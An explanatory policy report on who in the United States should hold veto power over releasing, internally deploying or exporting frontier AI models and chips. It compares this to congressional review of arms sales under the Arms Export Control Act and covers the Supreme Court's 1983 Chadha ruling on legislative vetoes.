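# Who should hold veto authority over deploying or transferring frontier AI systems

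## What does a veto over frontier AI mean, and which decisions could it cover?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A veto over frontier AI is the power to block a step someone else wants to take with such a model, or with the computer chips needed to build and run one. The step might be a public release, use inside the company that built the model, or a transfer abroad. In the United States, the candidates to hold this power are the executive branch, Congress, an independent body and the developer itself.

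### Models, chips and licences

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes how a developer makes a model. The developer starts with a neural network, a large web of simple processing units, and runs huge amounts of text, images and other data through it. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. Those strengths are the model's weights. By the end of training, they hold what the model has learned, and in practice they are a very large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, alter it or pass it on, which is why much of the argument about control is about who has the weights.

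The first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform huge numbers of calculations at once. Developers need them for training and for inference, the everyday running of a finished model (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the most advanced chips, which are made in partner countries, mainly by TSMC in Taiwan. That concentration gives the US government some say over who gets them.

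The US government controls AI chip exports through licences, which are official permission to send a controlled item to a particular destination or user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses licences for AI chips. A company that needs a licence may not ship without one.

### Six decisions someone might stop

| Decision | What happens | Can anyone undo it? |
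|---|---|---|
| Training a model | A developer produces new weights | The developer can halt a run, but finished weights can leak |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems use the model | Access can end at once; the work done with the model remains |
| Hosted release | Customers use the model on the company's servers and never receive the weights | Mostly |
| Publishing the weights | Anyone can download the model | No |
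| Exporting chips | Hardware goes to a buyer abroad | Later shipments can stop; delivered chips rarely come back |
| Selling remote access | A customer abroad rents time on chips in someone else's data centre | Yes for future use; models already trained remain |

Training is the earliest stage a veto could cover, and a developer can postpone a training run. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported such a delay at Anthropic. A company that trains a dangerous model but does not release it has still taken some risk, because the model's weights could be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but they cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

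*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and they can give internal systems permissions that no customer gets, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. A company can end this use immediately, but it cannot as easily undo what the model has contributed, which may include part of its successor's design. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, predicts that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies developing them. If so, a veto that applied only to public release would come after the company had started using the model.

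With a hosted release, customers use the model through an app or a programming interface and never receive the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer can then restrict who gets access, monitor what they do and roll the release back. The developer can also fix a fault for every user at once. Others may still copy some of the model's capability through distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Withdrawing a hosted model does not affect models already trained on its answers.

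Publishing the weights is the only step on the list that nobody can reverse. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a file, which hinders casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it or post it elsewhere. People can also strip safeguards much more easily from a model they run on their own machines. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer who keeps a model closed can still release it openly later, but can't undo an open release. The concession is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind their framework, the Chinese developer Z.AI, publishes open models itself.

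That asymmetry favours caution, but waiting also delays the benefits of open weights, which let outside researchers check a developer's claims, let hospitals or firms keep sensitive data on their own premises, and spread the technology beyond a few rich companies. For models too weak to be dangerous, Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may outweigh the added risk. Blocking one release also won't delay a capability for long if other developers are close behind. In February 2026 the same assessment put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

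Chips are physical goods, and a government can block a shipment much more easily than it can retrieve chips already delivered. Khawam cites two analysts at the Center for a New American Security, Janet Egan and James Sanders, who doubted that exporters' certifications about Chinese customers could be verified; the chips can change hands once inside China. BIS (2026) did not require bona fide data centre operators to stop using chips they already had in its guidance from May.

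Remote access is easier to reverse because the customer never takes possession of the hardware, so the operator can close the account. In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting around limits on shipments by renting computing power in third countries. Data centres already selling significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue, and otherwise face future export restrictions, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A regulator can therefore change its mind about a service already running, although it cannot recover a model that the customer trained in the meantime.

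The same rule removed the export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The licensing system now has a category for chips but none specifically for weights. This is a little odd, because sending weights to even one customer abroad is about as hard to undo as publishing them, since the customer can copy the file.

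### What makes something a veto

A veto is the power to block a decision, which even an influential adviser lacks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's plan includes an evaluator whose bad report might embarrass a company into delaying a deployment, but who could not block it. Anthropic's plan, modeled on aviation regulation, would give the government a veto by letting it block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

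Anyone designing a veto has to settle who holds it, what triggers it, how long it lasts and what happens if the holder does nothing. Most public argument is about the holder, but the other three can matter just as much because they determine whether the holder gets a real chance to say no.

The trigger may be an event, such as an application for a licence, or a measurement, such as a chip's processing power or a model's score on a safety test. The November rule on remote access combines the two. It applies when an exporter knows that chips will go into a data centre selling computing power to the companies concerned, and only above a set amount of that power. A trigger is fairly easy to define for chip exports, which involve a shipment and a buyer, but much harder for internal deployment. Kwon and Casper observe that companies can adjust internal systems continuously, with no launch date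 to trigger a review, and that outsiders get none of the signals that a public product generates. A rule that applies "before deployment" leaves unclear whether a model that engineers have used for months is already deployed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that in most of the cases it examined, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release.

A veto can last from a few days to indefinitely. A review period is a fixed time between official notice of a decision and its taking effect, and its value depends on what the reviewers can learn in that time. If an export licence is refused, the shipment can't leave the country until the licensing office reverses its decision or the applicant offers better terms. A statutory ban lasts until the legislature amends it, even if the reasons for it no longer apply.

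Vetoes differ in what happens when the holder does nothing. If a step requires the holder's prior approval, inaction blocks it. Under a disapproval rule, the step goes ahead unless the holder objects in time. Suppose the president wants to allow a sale abroad, the House of Representatives objects and the Senate does not. If the law requires a joint resolution of approval, which must become law before the decision can take effect, the House can stop the sale by declining to pass it. If the law instead provides for a joint resolution of disapproval, the House cannot stop the sale alone, because both chambers must pass the resolution and the president must sign it or Congress must override his veto. Even with the Senate's support, the House would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber for an override.

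The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on chip exports now before Congress, uses the disapproval form for some chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, describes a 30-day window in which Congress could block a proposed licence by enacting a joint resolution. Licensing offices usually work the opposite way, since an exporter who gets no answer has no licence. An office can also change the presumption it starts from. In January 2026, Khawam notes, BIS moved applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China from a "presumption of denial" to "case-by-case review". This improved applicants' chances, although the same office still decided on the same chips.

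The choice between the two defaults depends on which mistake is worse. Requiring prior approval guards against acting too hastily, which matters most for irreversible steps, but it also lets an understaffed or divided holder block a harmless release by failing to decide. Letting decisions proceed unless the holder objects avoids that delay in routine cases, but a dangerous decision could take effect while the holder is busy elsewhere.

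### The candidate holders

In this debate, "executives" can mean either the executive branch (the president and departments such as Commerce) or the people who run AI companies. Either group could hold the veto, and both already make similar decisions. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves or denies chip export licences, and company leaders decide whether a model is ready for customers.

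A board or safety committee has a veto if it can stop a launch that the chief executive wants. A chief executive who holds back the company's own model is showing restraint, since nobody has been overruled. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Most of the disagreement is over whether to require this or leave it to developers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the industry to police itself, and observes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic does not ask for sole authority, however. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for the government to have the power to "block or deter" a deployment when the model could well cause a catastrophe.

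Congress could reserve some decisions for itself, as it partly does with weapons. It could also create an independent agency, a government body whose heads, by statute, the president cannot dismiss at will. Such an agency appeals because specialists would make the decisions, somewhat insulated from elections and share prices.

### Why arms sales are the usual comparison

The Arms Export Control Act (AECA) requires the executive branch to notify Congress before it approves a major foreign arms sale, and gives Congress a limited time to object. In December 2025, as the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that House Republicans wanted the same kind of oversight for AI chips. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee and sponsored the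 AI OVERWATCH Act, explicitly compared the bill to arms sales review in the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025). When the committee advanced the bill, it stressed that Congress has reviewed major foreign arms sales since 1976.

The parallel with arms sales is close for chips. Like a missile, a shipment of GPUs has a buyer, a destination and a date, needs official permission, and is difficult to get back. The parallel is looser for models, partly because most frontier AI belongs to private firms that can decide on their own to use a model internally or offer it to the public. Private contractors build weapons too, but a major sale abroad needs the executive branch's approval, so Congress always has a government decision to review. Congress could review a company's decision about a model only if the law first required the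 company to bring that decision to the government.

The other difference is speed. A fighter aircraft may serve for decades, so a month's review matters little to its buyer. New frontier models appear every few months, so the same review could take up a good part of a model's time at the frontier. Amodei (2026) complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can change beyond recognition in the several years Congress may need to act. That complaint is fair for ordinary legislation but applies less to arms-sale review, which has deadlines measured in days. The review is that fast because Congress accepts that a sale will proceed if Congress does nothing.

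## How does Congress review an arms sale, from notice to delivery?

Congress first gave itself a deadline of this kind in December 1974, when it amended the Foreign Military Sales Act. The Nelson-Bingham amendment, named after its sponsors, Senator Gaylord Nelson and Representative Jonathan Bingham, required the president to notify Congress before offering a foreign buyer $25 million or more of defence articles or services. The two chambers then had 20 days to stop the offer by voting against it. In June 1976 Congress lengthened the period to 30 days and added a lower threshold of $7 million for major weapons systems. The same amendments renamed the law the Arms Export Control Act (AECA), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet*. Section 36 of the Act still governs the review, although Congress had to change the form of the vote after a 1983 Supreme Court ruling.

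An informal stage precedes the statutory one. On February 18, 1976, Lieutenant General H.M. Fish, who ran the Pentagon's arms sales agency, wrote to Senator Hubert Humphrey and promised to give Congress classified notice of sales before the official notice. *Arms Sales* (2026), a guide to the procedure by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, traces today's informal notices to that letter. The AECA does not require them, so an administration can shorten or skip this stage.

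### Which sales come before Congress

A foreign government can buy American weapons in two ways. In a foreign military sale, the US government is the seller and sets out the terms in a Letter of Offer and Acceptance. In a direct commercial sale, the buyer deals with the manufacturer, which needs an export licence from the State Department. Congress reviews both kinds of sale and can block the letter of offer in the first or the licence in the second. AI chip exports work more like direct commercial sales.

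Only sales above a certain value need advance notice. The thresholds depend on the buyer and on the goods:

| Buyer | Review period | Major defence equipment | Other defence articles or services | Design and construction (government sales) | Firearms (commercial sales) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, its members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand | 15 days | $25 million | $100 million | $300 million | $1 million |
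| All others | 30 days | $14 million | $50 million | $200 million | $1 million |

Major defence equipment roughly means the weapons systems that cost the most to develop or produce, such as fighter aircraft. Allies get the shorter period and higher thresholds only if the sale involves no country outside their group.

Congress set these thresholds as fixed dollar amounts and has rarely changed them. The $14 million and $50 million figures date from 1981, and the allied thresholds for equipment and other articles date from 2002. Inflation has therefore brought sales that are smaller in real terms under review. Adjusted for consumer prices, $14 million in 1981 is roughly $50 million today, and $25 million in 2002 is roughly $45 million.

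On July 22, 2025, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 27 to 23, along party lines, to raise the thresholds. Shetty (2025) reported in *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight* that the bill would raise the $14 million threshold to $30 million and the $25 million threshold for allies to $105 million. The first increase is smaller than inflation would justify, but the second is more than twice as large as inflation would justify. Even the Trump administration had asked only for a threshold of $55 million or more for NATO allies. Colby Goodman of Transparency International U.S. told Shetty that the change would not speed up sales, because most of the delay occurs within the executive branch.

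The bill has not become law. *H.R. 3613 (119th) Bill Overview*, on the legislation-tracking site PolicySoup, lists it at the committee stage. The Congressional Research Service updated its guide again in May 2026, and a summary of that version by Legis1, a political news service, gives the same thresholds and review periods. The text of section 36 in the U.S. Code's *Reports and certifications to Congress on military exports* was also unchanged as of November 11, 2026.

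The review also covers a few exports licensed by the Commerce Department, which also licenses AI chip exports. Major defence equipment in the "600 series", one part of Commerce's control list, falls under the same notice rules as other arms. Commerce must also notify Congress before it licenses certain exports of semiautomatic firearms worth $4 million or more. AI chips are elsewhere on the list and require no such notice, but these cases show that congressional notice can work with a Commerce licence.

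### Tiered review and holds

The State Department first tells the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee informally that a major sale is coming. Since 2012 it has done this through a process called tiered review, which gives the committees 20 to 40 calendar days before formal notice, depending on the weapon and the buyer. The committees hear about commercial sales even earlier because the department forwards licence applications as soon as they arrive, but it does not do the same for government sales.

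During this stage members can ask questions and object in private. Tina Kaidanow, then an acting assistant secretary of state, told a House subcommittee in 2017 that confidentiality protects relations with the buyer's government. Confidentiality also makes it easier for the administration to drop a weapon from the package or attach a condition, because it hasn't yet publicly committed to the sale.

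A senior committee member who still objects can place a hold on the sale. The State Department "generally will not formally notify" Congress of a sale under a hold, according to a 2020 report by the department's inspector general, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. The inspector general added that nothing precludes the department from going ahead anyway.

As long as an administration respects holds, a single member can delay a sale that both chambers might be unable to stop. The Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* describes holds as "one of the few practical instruments Congress has" to intervene. But voters can't easily judge holds, because the member doesn't have to win a vote or explain the objection in public.

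### Formal notice and the clock

When the president is ready to proceed with a sale, the administration formally notifies Congress by sending a numbered certification to the Speaker of the House and the two committees. The Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency sends the notices for government sales, and the State Department sends those for commercial sales.

Congress learns more about government sales than about commercial ones. For a government sale, the U.S. Code requires the certification to identify the buyer, the price and the goods, describe how sensitive the technology is, and justify the sale. On request, the committees can get answers on 16 further points, including whether the sale would contribute to an arms race, how it would change the regional military balance, and whether other countries offer something comparable. For a commercial sale, the basic certification covers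 little more than the destination, the value and the goods. The committees can ask for more, including an analysis of the effect on arms control, but the list is much shorter. A law that applied the commercial procedure to AI chips would therefore give Congress less information than the government procedure would, unless it required more disclosure.

The review period runs in calendar days from the day Congress receives the certification, so weekends, holidays and recesses all count. The exact starting point is somewhat uncertain because in the Senate the period appears to begin only when the notice is published in the *Congressional Record*.

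### Why a senator can force a vote and a House member cannot

To stop the sale during this period, Congress has to enact a joint resolution of disapproval. Senators have a fast track for this, which Congress wrote into the 1976 Act and which overrides the Senate's standing rules. It deals in turn with each of the usual ways to bury a bill:

- The Foreign Relations Committee has 10 calendar days after a senator introduces the resolution to report it back to the full Senate.
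- If the committee fails to report, any senator who favours the resolution can move to discharge it, which means taking it out of the committee's hands. The motion is privileged, so the leadership cannot keep it off the floor, and debate on it lasts at most an hour.
- The motion to begin considering the resolution is privileged as well.
- Debate on the resolution itself lasts at most 10 hours, and senators cannot amend it or send it back to committee.

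The limit on debate lets a disapproval resolution pass the Senate with a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Opponents can still defeat the resolution earlier by voting down the motion to discharge.

For government sales to allies, a motion to discharge the committee is allowed after 5 days instead of 10, to fit the 15-day review period. Congress did not shorten this wait for commercial sales to allies, so if the committee holds a resolution for the full 10 days, at most 5 days are left for the remaining steps.

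The House fast-tracks a resolution only after its Foreign Affairs Committee has reported it. A motion to take up a reported resolution is "highly privileged", which puts it ahead of most other business. But the AECA provides no way to discharge the House committee, so the committee can block a resolution by not acting on it. The House's general discharge rule requires the signatures of a majority of members and applies only after a measure has spent 30 legislative days (days when the House is in session) in committee. The arms-sale review period will normally have ended by then.

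Even after a House committee reports a resolution, its progress usually depends on the majority party's leaders. The statute would let members offer amendments on the floor, which could take up time, but the House would probably adopt a special rule to limit debate and exclude amendments. That rule would come from the Rules Committee, which the majority controls. A lone senator can put colleagues on the record about a sale, whereas a House member needs the cooperation of the committee that reports the resolution, which the majority also controls.

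### A $60 million sale, day by day

Suppose the US government wants to sell $60 million of defence articles, none of them major defence equipment, to a country outside the allied group. The sale is above the $50 million threshold, so Congress has 30 days. (The same package for Norway, a NATO member, would fall below the $100 million threshold and need no notice at all.) If the State Department allows the full 40 days of tiered review and nobody places a hold, the calendar might look like this:

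| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 22 | The State Department informally notifies the two committees |
| Tuesday, June 1 | Congress receives formal notice and the 30-day clock starts |
| Thursday, June 3 | A senator introduces a joint resolution of disapproval |
| Monday, June 14 | The committee's 10 days are over and a senator can move to discharge |
| Thursday, July 1 | Last day to enact the resolution within the review period |
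| Friday, July 2 | The government can issue the letter of offer |

In practice, Congress has less than 30 days to pass the resolution, because the AECA requires Congress to *enact* it within that time, and a resolution that has passed both chambers still has to go to the president. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If the resolution reaches the president on Friday, June 18, those ten days end on June 30, which leaves one day for both chambers to override a veto.

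If the Senate committee uses all its time, Congress has about one working week, from June 14 to June 18, to pass the resolution in both chambers and still be sure of a chance to override a veto. The last day for a vote that counts under the review provision is July 1, and if the president is determined to sell, that vote would have to be the override. The 15-day review period for allies leaves much less time, because the president's ten days to act on the resolution take up most of it.

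Supporters of the resolution can save time by introducing it on the day of formal notice, and the committee can report early. The supporters may already have a draft, because the committees have known about the sale since April. Without the informal stage, members would have to study the sale, draft a resolution and find the votes in the same 30 days.

A recess can remove even that week. If the department sent formal notice on Monday, August 2, 2027, Congress's deadline would be Wednesday, September 1. Congress usually spends August away and returns after Labor Day, which falls on September 6 that year. Congress's deadline would keep running during the recess, but the 10 days the Senate committee has before a senator can force a vote can pause, because the fast-track rules leave out certain periods of adjournment.

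### The emergency waiver

The U.S. Code lets the president skip the review period, but the certification must state that "an emergency exists which requires such sale" for national security. The wording for commercial licences is almost identical.

The certification must then include a detailed justification that describes the emergency circumstances that require immediate action and discusses the national security interests involved. Once Congress has received the certification, the government can issue the letter of offer or the licence at once.

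The statute gives Congress little basis for disputing a president's claim that an emergency exists. Section 36 defines several other terms but not "emergency", and nobody outside the executive branch has to agree that there is one. The section also sets no limit on the number or value of the sales a president can make this way.

Section 614 of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 contains a tighter waiver. It lets the president set aside the AECA for up to $750 million of cash arms sales a year, with no more than $500 million for any one country. The president must determine that the sales are vital to national security, consult four congressional committees first and give them a written justification. The money limits matter most because a president who reaches them has to return to the ordinary procedure.

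### From the end of the clock to delivery

When the review period ends, or a waiver cuts it short, the government can sign the contract or license the export. Congress can still stop the sale by passing an ordinary law any time before the goods are delivered. The Congressional Research Service notes that such a law can be a separate bill or a rider, a clause attached to a larger bill such as one that funds the government. A rider can work better because the president may not want to veto the whole bill over one sale.

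If Congress cancels a sale after the contract is signed, it does more damage to relations with the buyer than if it acts earlier, and the US government may have to pay for breaking the agreement. The power to cancel after signing still matters for aircraft and missiles, because years can pass between the signing and the last delivery. It would matter less for chips, which can ship much sooner.

Two further rules help Congress use the time before delivery. Since 2014, the chair and the senior minority member of either committee have been able to jointly request notice of a shipment under a government sale, which the president must then give at least 30 days ahead. And if the seller upgrades a weapon's technology or capability after Congress has reviewed the sale, the president must report and justify the upgrade at least 45 days before delivery. This duty lasts for ten years after the original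 notice. An upgrade that is expensive enough counts as a new sale and needs its own certification, which starts a new review period. Any review of AI models would need a similar rule and would use it far more often, because developers keep changing a model after its first release.

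## Why can Congress not block a sale by its own vote alone?

In the 1970s Congress gave itself much more power over arms sales than it has today. It could stop a sale with a concurrent resolution, which both chambers must pass but which never goes to the president. This was a legislative veto, a vote by one or both chambers or by a committee that cancels an executive decision without becoming law. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in a case about a student who had overstayed a visa. The ruling still limits what Congress can write into a law on chips or models.

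### A student visa and a House resolution

Jagdish Rai Chadha, a Kenyan-born man with a British passport, came to the United States in 1966 on a student visa and stayed after it expired in 1972. Immigration law at the time let the attorney general suspend the deportation of someone who had lived in the country for at least seven years, had good moral character and would suffer extreme hardship if forced to leave. In June 1974 an immigration judge, acting for the attorney general, found that Chadha qualified.

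The attorney general had to report each suspension to Congress, and either chamber could cancel it by passing a resolution before the end of its following session. Congress took no action on Chadha's case for almost a year and a half. On December 12, 1975, a week before the deadline, Representative Joshua Eilberg introduced a resolution to cancel the suspensions granted to Chadha and five others, out of 340 people whose cases the committee had reviewed. The House passed it four days later with no debate and no recorded vote. Nobody had printed the text or given it to other members. Eilberg told them only that the six did not meet the legal requirements, particularly on hardship.

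The House may not have understood what it was doing. A year earlier, Eilberg had assured a colleague that a similar resolution merely confirmed what the attorney general intended, when it in fact overruled the attorney general.

Chadha went to court. The immigration service agreed that the veto was unconstitutional but would have carried out the deportation anyway, so the House and Senate sent their own lawyers to defend the law. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with him. Six of them joined an opinion broad enough to end every kind of legislative veto.

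### Why the House vote counted as lawmaking

Chief Justice Warren Burger's majority opinion rests on two rules in Article I of the Constitution. The House and the Senate must both pass a bill (bicameralism), and Congress must then present it to the president to sign or veto (presentment). At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, James Madison worried that Congress would get around the president's veto by calling a law a "resolution" or a "vote". The Convention therefore extended presentment to every order, resolution or vote that needs the agreement of both chambers.

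Still, a chamber can do many things without the president, such as setting its own internal rules. The majority distinguished these from lawmaking by looking at what the action did. An action is legislative if its purpose and effect are to alter the rights or duties of people outside the legislative branch. The House resolution met this test because Chadha could have stayed without it, and the attorney general had to deport him once it passed. The majority also reasoned that without the veto provision, Congress could have forced the deportation, if at all, only by passing a law.

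Burger then listed the powers that the Constitution gives to one chamber alone. The House can impeach, and the Senate can try impeachments, confirm appointments and approve treaties. Since the framers had spelled these exceptions out, the majority refused to infer another.

The U.S. Supreme Court said a statute cannot amend Article I. This answered the argument that each use of the veto was valid because the immigration law containing it had properly passed both chambers. Congress may give a decision to the attorney general and may take it back, but it must do both by law. The veto's convenience and popularity did not change the result, although by one count Congress put 295 such provisions in 196 statutes between 1932 and 1975.

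The same reasoning applies to arms sales. A concurrent resolution would have barred the executive branch from making an offer that the AECA otherwise allowed, and would have deprived the buyer and the manufacturer of a deal. A resolution cancelling a chip export licence would likewise deprive the exporter of a sale.

### Powell's narrower ground and White's warning

Justice Lewis Powell agreed that Chadha should win but thought the majority had ruled too broadly. In his view, the House had wrongly acted as a court by deciding that six named people did not meet a legal standard, without giving them a hearing or a lawyer. Powell would have decided the case on that ground alone, without ruling on the many other veto provisions.

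Under Powell's approach, the arms-sale veto might have survived because selling aircraft to a foreign government is more a policy choice than a ruling on someone's legal status. A veto over one company's chip licence would have been harder to defend because it is closer to judging an individual application.

Justice Byron White dissented, and an appendix to his opinion lists more than 50 statutes that the ruling threatened, including the AECA. White thought the ruling left Congress with two bad options. It could try to write laws detailed enough to settle every case in advance, or it could hand broad power to the executive branch and independent agencies with no sure way to check how they used it. The legislative veto had let Congress avoid this choice. Congress had rejected 23 of the 115 plans to reorganise the government that presidents submitted under laws with a veto. Either chamber could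 also stop a president from delaying spending that Congress had approved, and they had done so 65 times.

White's legal argument was that Congress already lets agencies make rules with the force of law without a vote in either chamber or the president's signature, so it should also be able to keep a check on that power. The majority replied that an agency must stay within its statute and courts can enforce the limits, whereas a chamber casting a veto faces no such check.

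That reply is persuasive about Chadha, whom the House ordered out of the country almost without explanation, but weaker about decisions to approve something. White pointed out that no court had ever reviewed a decision to suspend a deportation, because the only person affected was happy with it. Similarly, when the government grants an export licence, the exporter and the buyer both have what they wanted, so it is hard to find anyone with standing to sue. Courts are therefore a poor substitute for Congress as a check on exports that should not have gone ahead.

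White also argued that the veto preserved the division of power set by Article I. Chadha was already deportable, and that would change only if the attorney general, the House and the Senate all agreed, as they would have to under an ordinary bill. This is an elegant defence of a one-house veto, but it doesn't fit the AECA's version well. Under the AECA, the president and one chamber could let a sale go ahead over the other chamber's objection. White conceded that a two-house veto "may present a different question".

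### Two chambers were not enough either

The other justices addressed that question thirteen days after *Chadha*. In *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Consumer Energy Council* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a group of lower-court rulings without writing an opinion. The lead case concerned a one-house veto over natural gas pricing rules. A federal appeals court had unanimously struck down that veto in January 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

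A companion case, *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, mattered for arms sales because it involved a veto by both chambers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had spent several years writing a rule on what used-car dealers must tell buyers, including about warranties, and announced it in August 1981. Congress vetoed the rule, and two consumer groups sued. The veto satisfied bicameralism because both chambers had taken part, but it was still invalid because the president had never had the chance to sign or veto the resolution. The AECA's concurrent resolution had the same flaw.

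White dissented again, partly because the FTC is an independent agency. The president does not approve its rules, so in White's view a congressional veto took nothing away from the president. He worried that striking the veto down would leave such agencies as "a fourth branch of the government" that neither Congress nor the president directly controls. This matters for AI because some proposals would let an independent agency make the decision on frontier models. Congress could create such an agency but could not keep a veto over its individual decisions.

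Both rulings also raised the question of what happens to the rest of a law when its veto provision is struck down. In *Chadha* the U.S. Supreme Court removed the veto and left the attorney general's power intact, relying on a clause in the statute that required courts to preserve whatever they could. Justice William Rehnquist, joined by White, objected that Congress would never have granted the power without the veto. The history partly supports them, since Congress had repeatedly refused to let the executive branch make the final decision on these deportations, and the ruling left the executive branch with that authority.

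A new law on AI exports could guard against this by stating that if a court strikes down the congressional check, the power to approve the exports also ends.

### The 1986 amendment

For two and a half years after *Chadha*, the AECA still provided for a concurrent resolution that no president would have had to obey. Congress fixed this on February 12, 1986. In the part of the Act on transfers from one foreign country to another, the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 99-247* (1986) replaced "adopt" with "enact" and "a concurrent resolution disapproving" with "a law prohibiting". It made the matching change for direct sales, which Congress can now block only with a joint resolution of disapproval.

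Mortsolf's *Revisiting the Legislative Veto Issue* called the amendment "unheralded, yet highly significant" and described it as the correction of a procedural defect. The procedural description is accurate but understates the change. In practice, Congress now needs enough votes to override a veto, because the resolution goes to the president who proposed the sale. Unsurprisingly, Reagan's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1986) declared "no objection" to the bill.

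Congress could have required a joint resolution of *approval* for some or all major sales. *Chadha* allows this because such a resolution passes both chambers and goes to the president like any other bill. Congress instead kept the old arrangement, in which a sale proceeds unless Congress acts, and accepted that blocking one would be much harder.

### Counting the votes

The House has 435 members and the Senate has 100. If all of them vote, the rules compare as follows:

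| Rule | Votes needed to stop a sale that the president wants | Lawful since 1983? |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by one chamber | 218 representatives *or* 51 senators | No |
| Concurrent resolution of disapproval (the AECA's old rule) | 218 representatives *and* 51 senators | No |
| Joint resolution of disapproval (the AECA since 1986) | 290 representatives *and* 67 senators | Yes |
| Joint resolution of approval | 218 representatives *or* 51 senators | Yes |

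Congress must now use a joint resolution, which the president can veto, instead of a concurrent one, so opponents of a sale need another 72 representatives and 16 senators to override a veto. A president can therefore save a sale with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators. The Congressional Research Service records that in June 1986 the Senate voted 66 to 34, one vote short of overriding President Reagan's veto of a resolution against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia, and the sale went ahead.

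Under an approval rule, those 34 senators could not have saved the sale, because the president would have needed a majority in both chambers. (A tie in the Senate would have stopped it unless the vice president voted in favour.) Three-fifths of each chamber, or 261 representatives and 60 senators, could block a sale that needed Congress's approval. If Congress had to disapprove the sale instead, the president could veto the disapproval, and those members would fall short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto.

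The last row of the table requires the same votes as the first. An approval rule lawfully gives each chamber alone the blocking power that the House used against Chadha. This is lawful because the president has no power to make the sale until Congress grants it, so a chamber that votes no is declining to pass a law. A chamber that uses a legislative veto is trying to take away, on its own, a power the president already has.

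Under an approval rule, a sale would also fail if Congress did nothing, so leaders could block it by refusing to schedule a vote, and 41 senators could block it by filibuster. A fair version would need a fast track, like the one the AECA gives disapproval resolutions in the Senate, so that a sale failed only if a majority voted against it.

Congress also needs time to consider individual cases, as the history of the immigration law behind *Chadha* shows. After 1924, deportable immigrants could stay only if Congress passed a private bill, a law that applies to a named person. The House once spent more than five hours on four such bills and finished none. In 1940 Congress let the attorney general suspend deportations unless both chambers objected. In 1948 it switched to requiring both chambers to approve each case, and within about a year the House Judiciary Committee reported that this was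 "not workable" with thousands of cases a year. Congress replaced that requirement with the one-house veto in 1952.

An approval rule for every AI chip licence could easily fail in the same way. It makes more sense for a small number of very large or irreversible decisions. Congress already uses such a rule for a narrow class of budget decisions. Under a 1974 law, a president who wants to cancel spending permanently, rather than just delay it, needs Congress to pass a law approving the cancellation. One bill on AI chip exports would also require approval.

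### What else Congress may still do

*Chadha* left Congress with several other ways to control a decision it has delegated, and the U.S. Supreme Court named some of them in its footnotes. The mildest is a review period like the AECA's. In 1941 the Court had accepted a similar arrangement for the rules of procedure in federal courts, which could not take effect until Congress had time to study them. Congress used the delay in 1973 to pass a law that stopped a proposed set of evidence rules from taking effect, and it enacted its own revised version in January 1975. White objected that, even with a waiting period, Congress still has to pass a law before time runs out.

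If a ban is already in law, Congress does not have to block a sale before a deadline. Khawam gives two examples. Section 40 of the AECA prohibits weapons exports to governments that sponsor terrorism, and the president can make an exception only by notifying Congress and finding that the deal is essential to national security. In its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1999, Congress reclassified commercial satellites as defence articles because it feared that technology was leaking to China, which moved their licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department. Congress could also reclassify AI chips as defence articles. The State Department would then license them under the AECA, which already requires notice to Congress for large sales.

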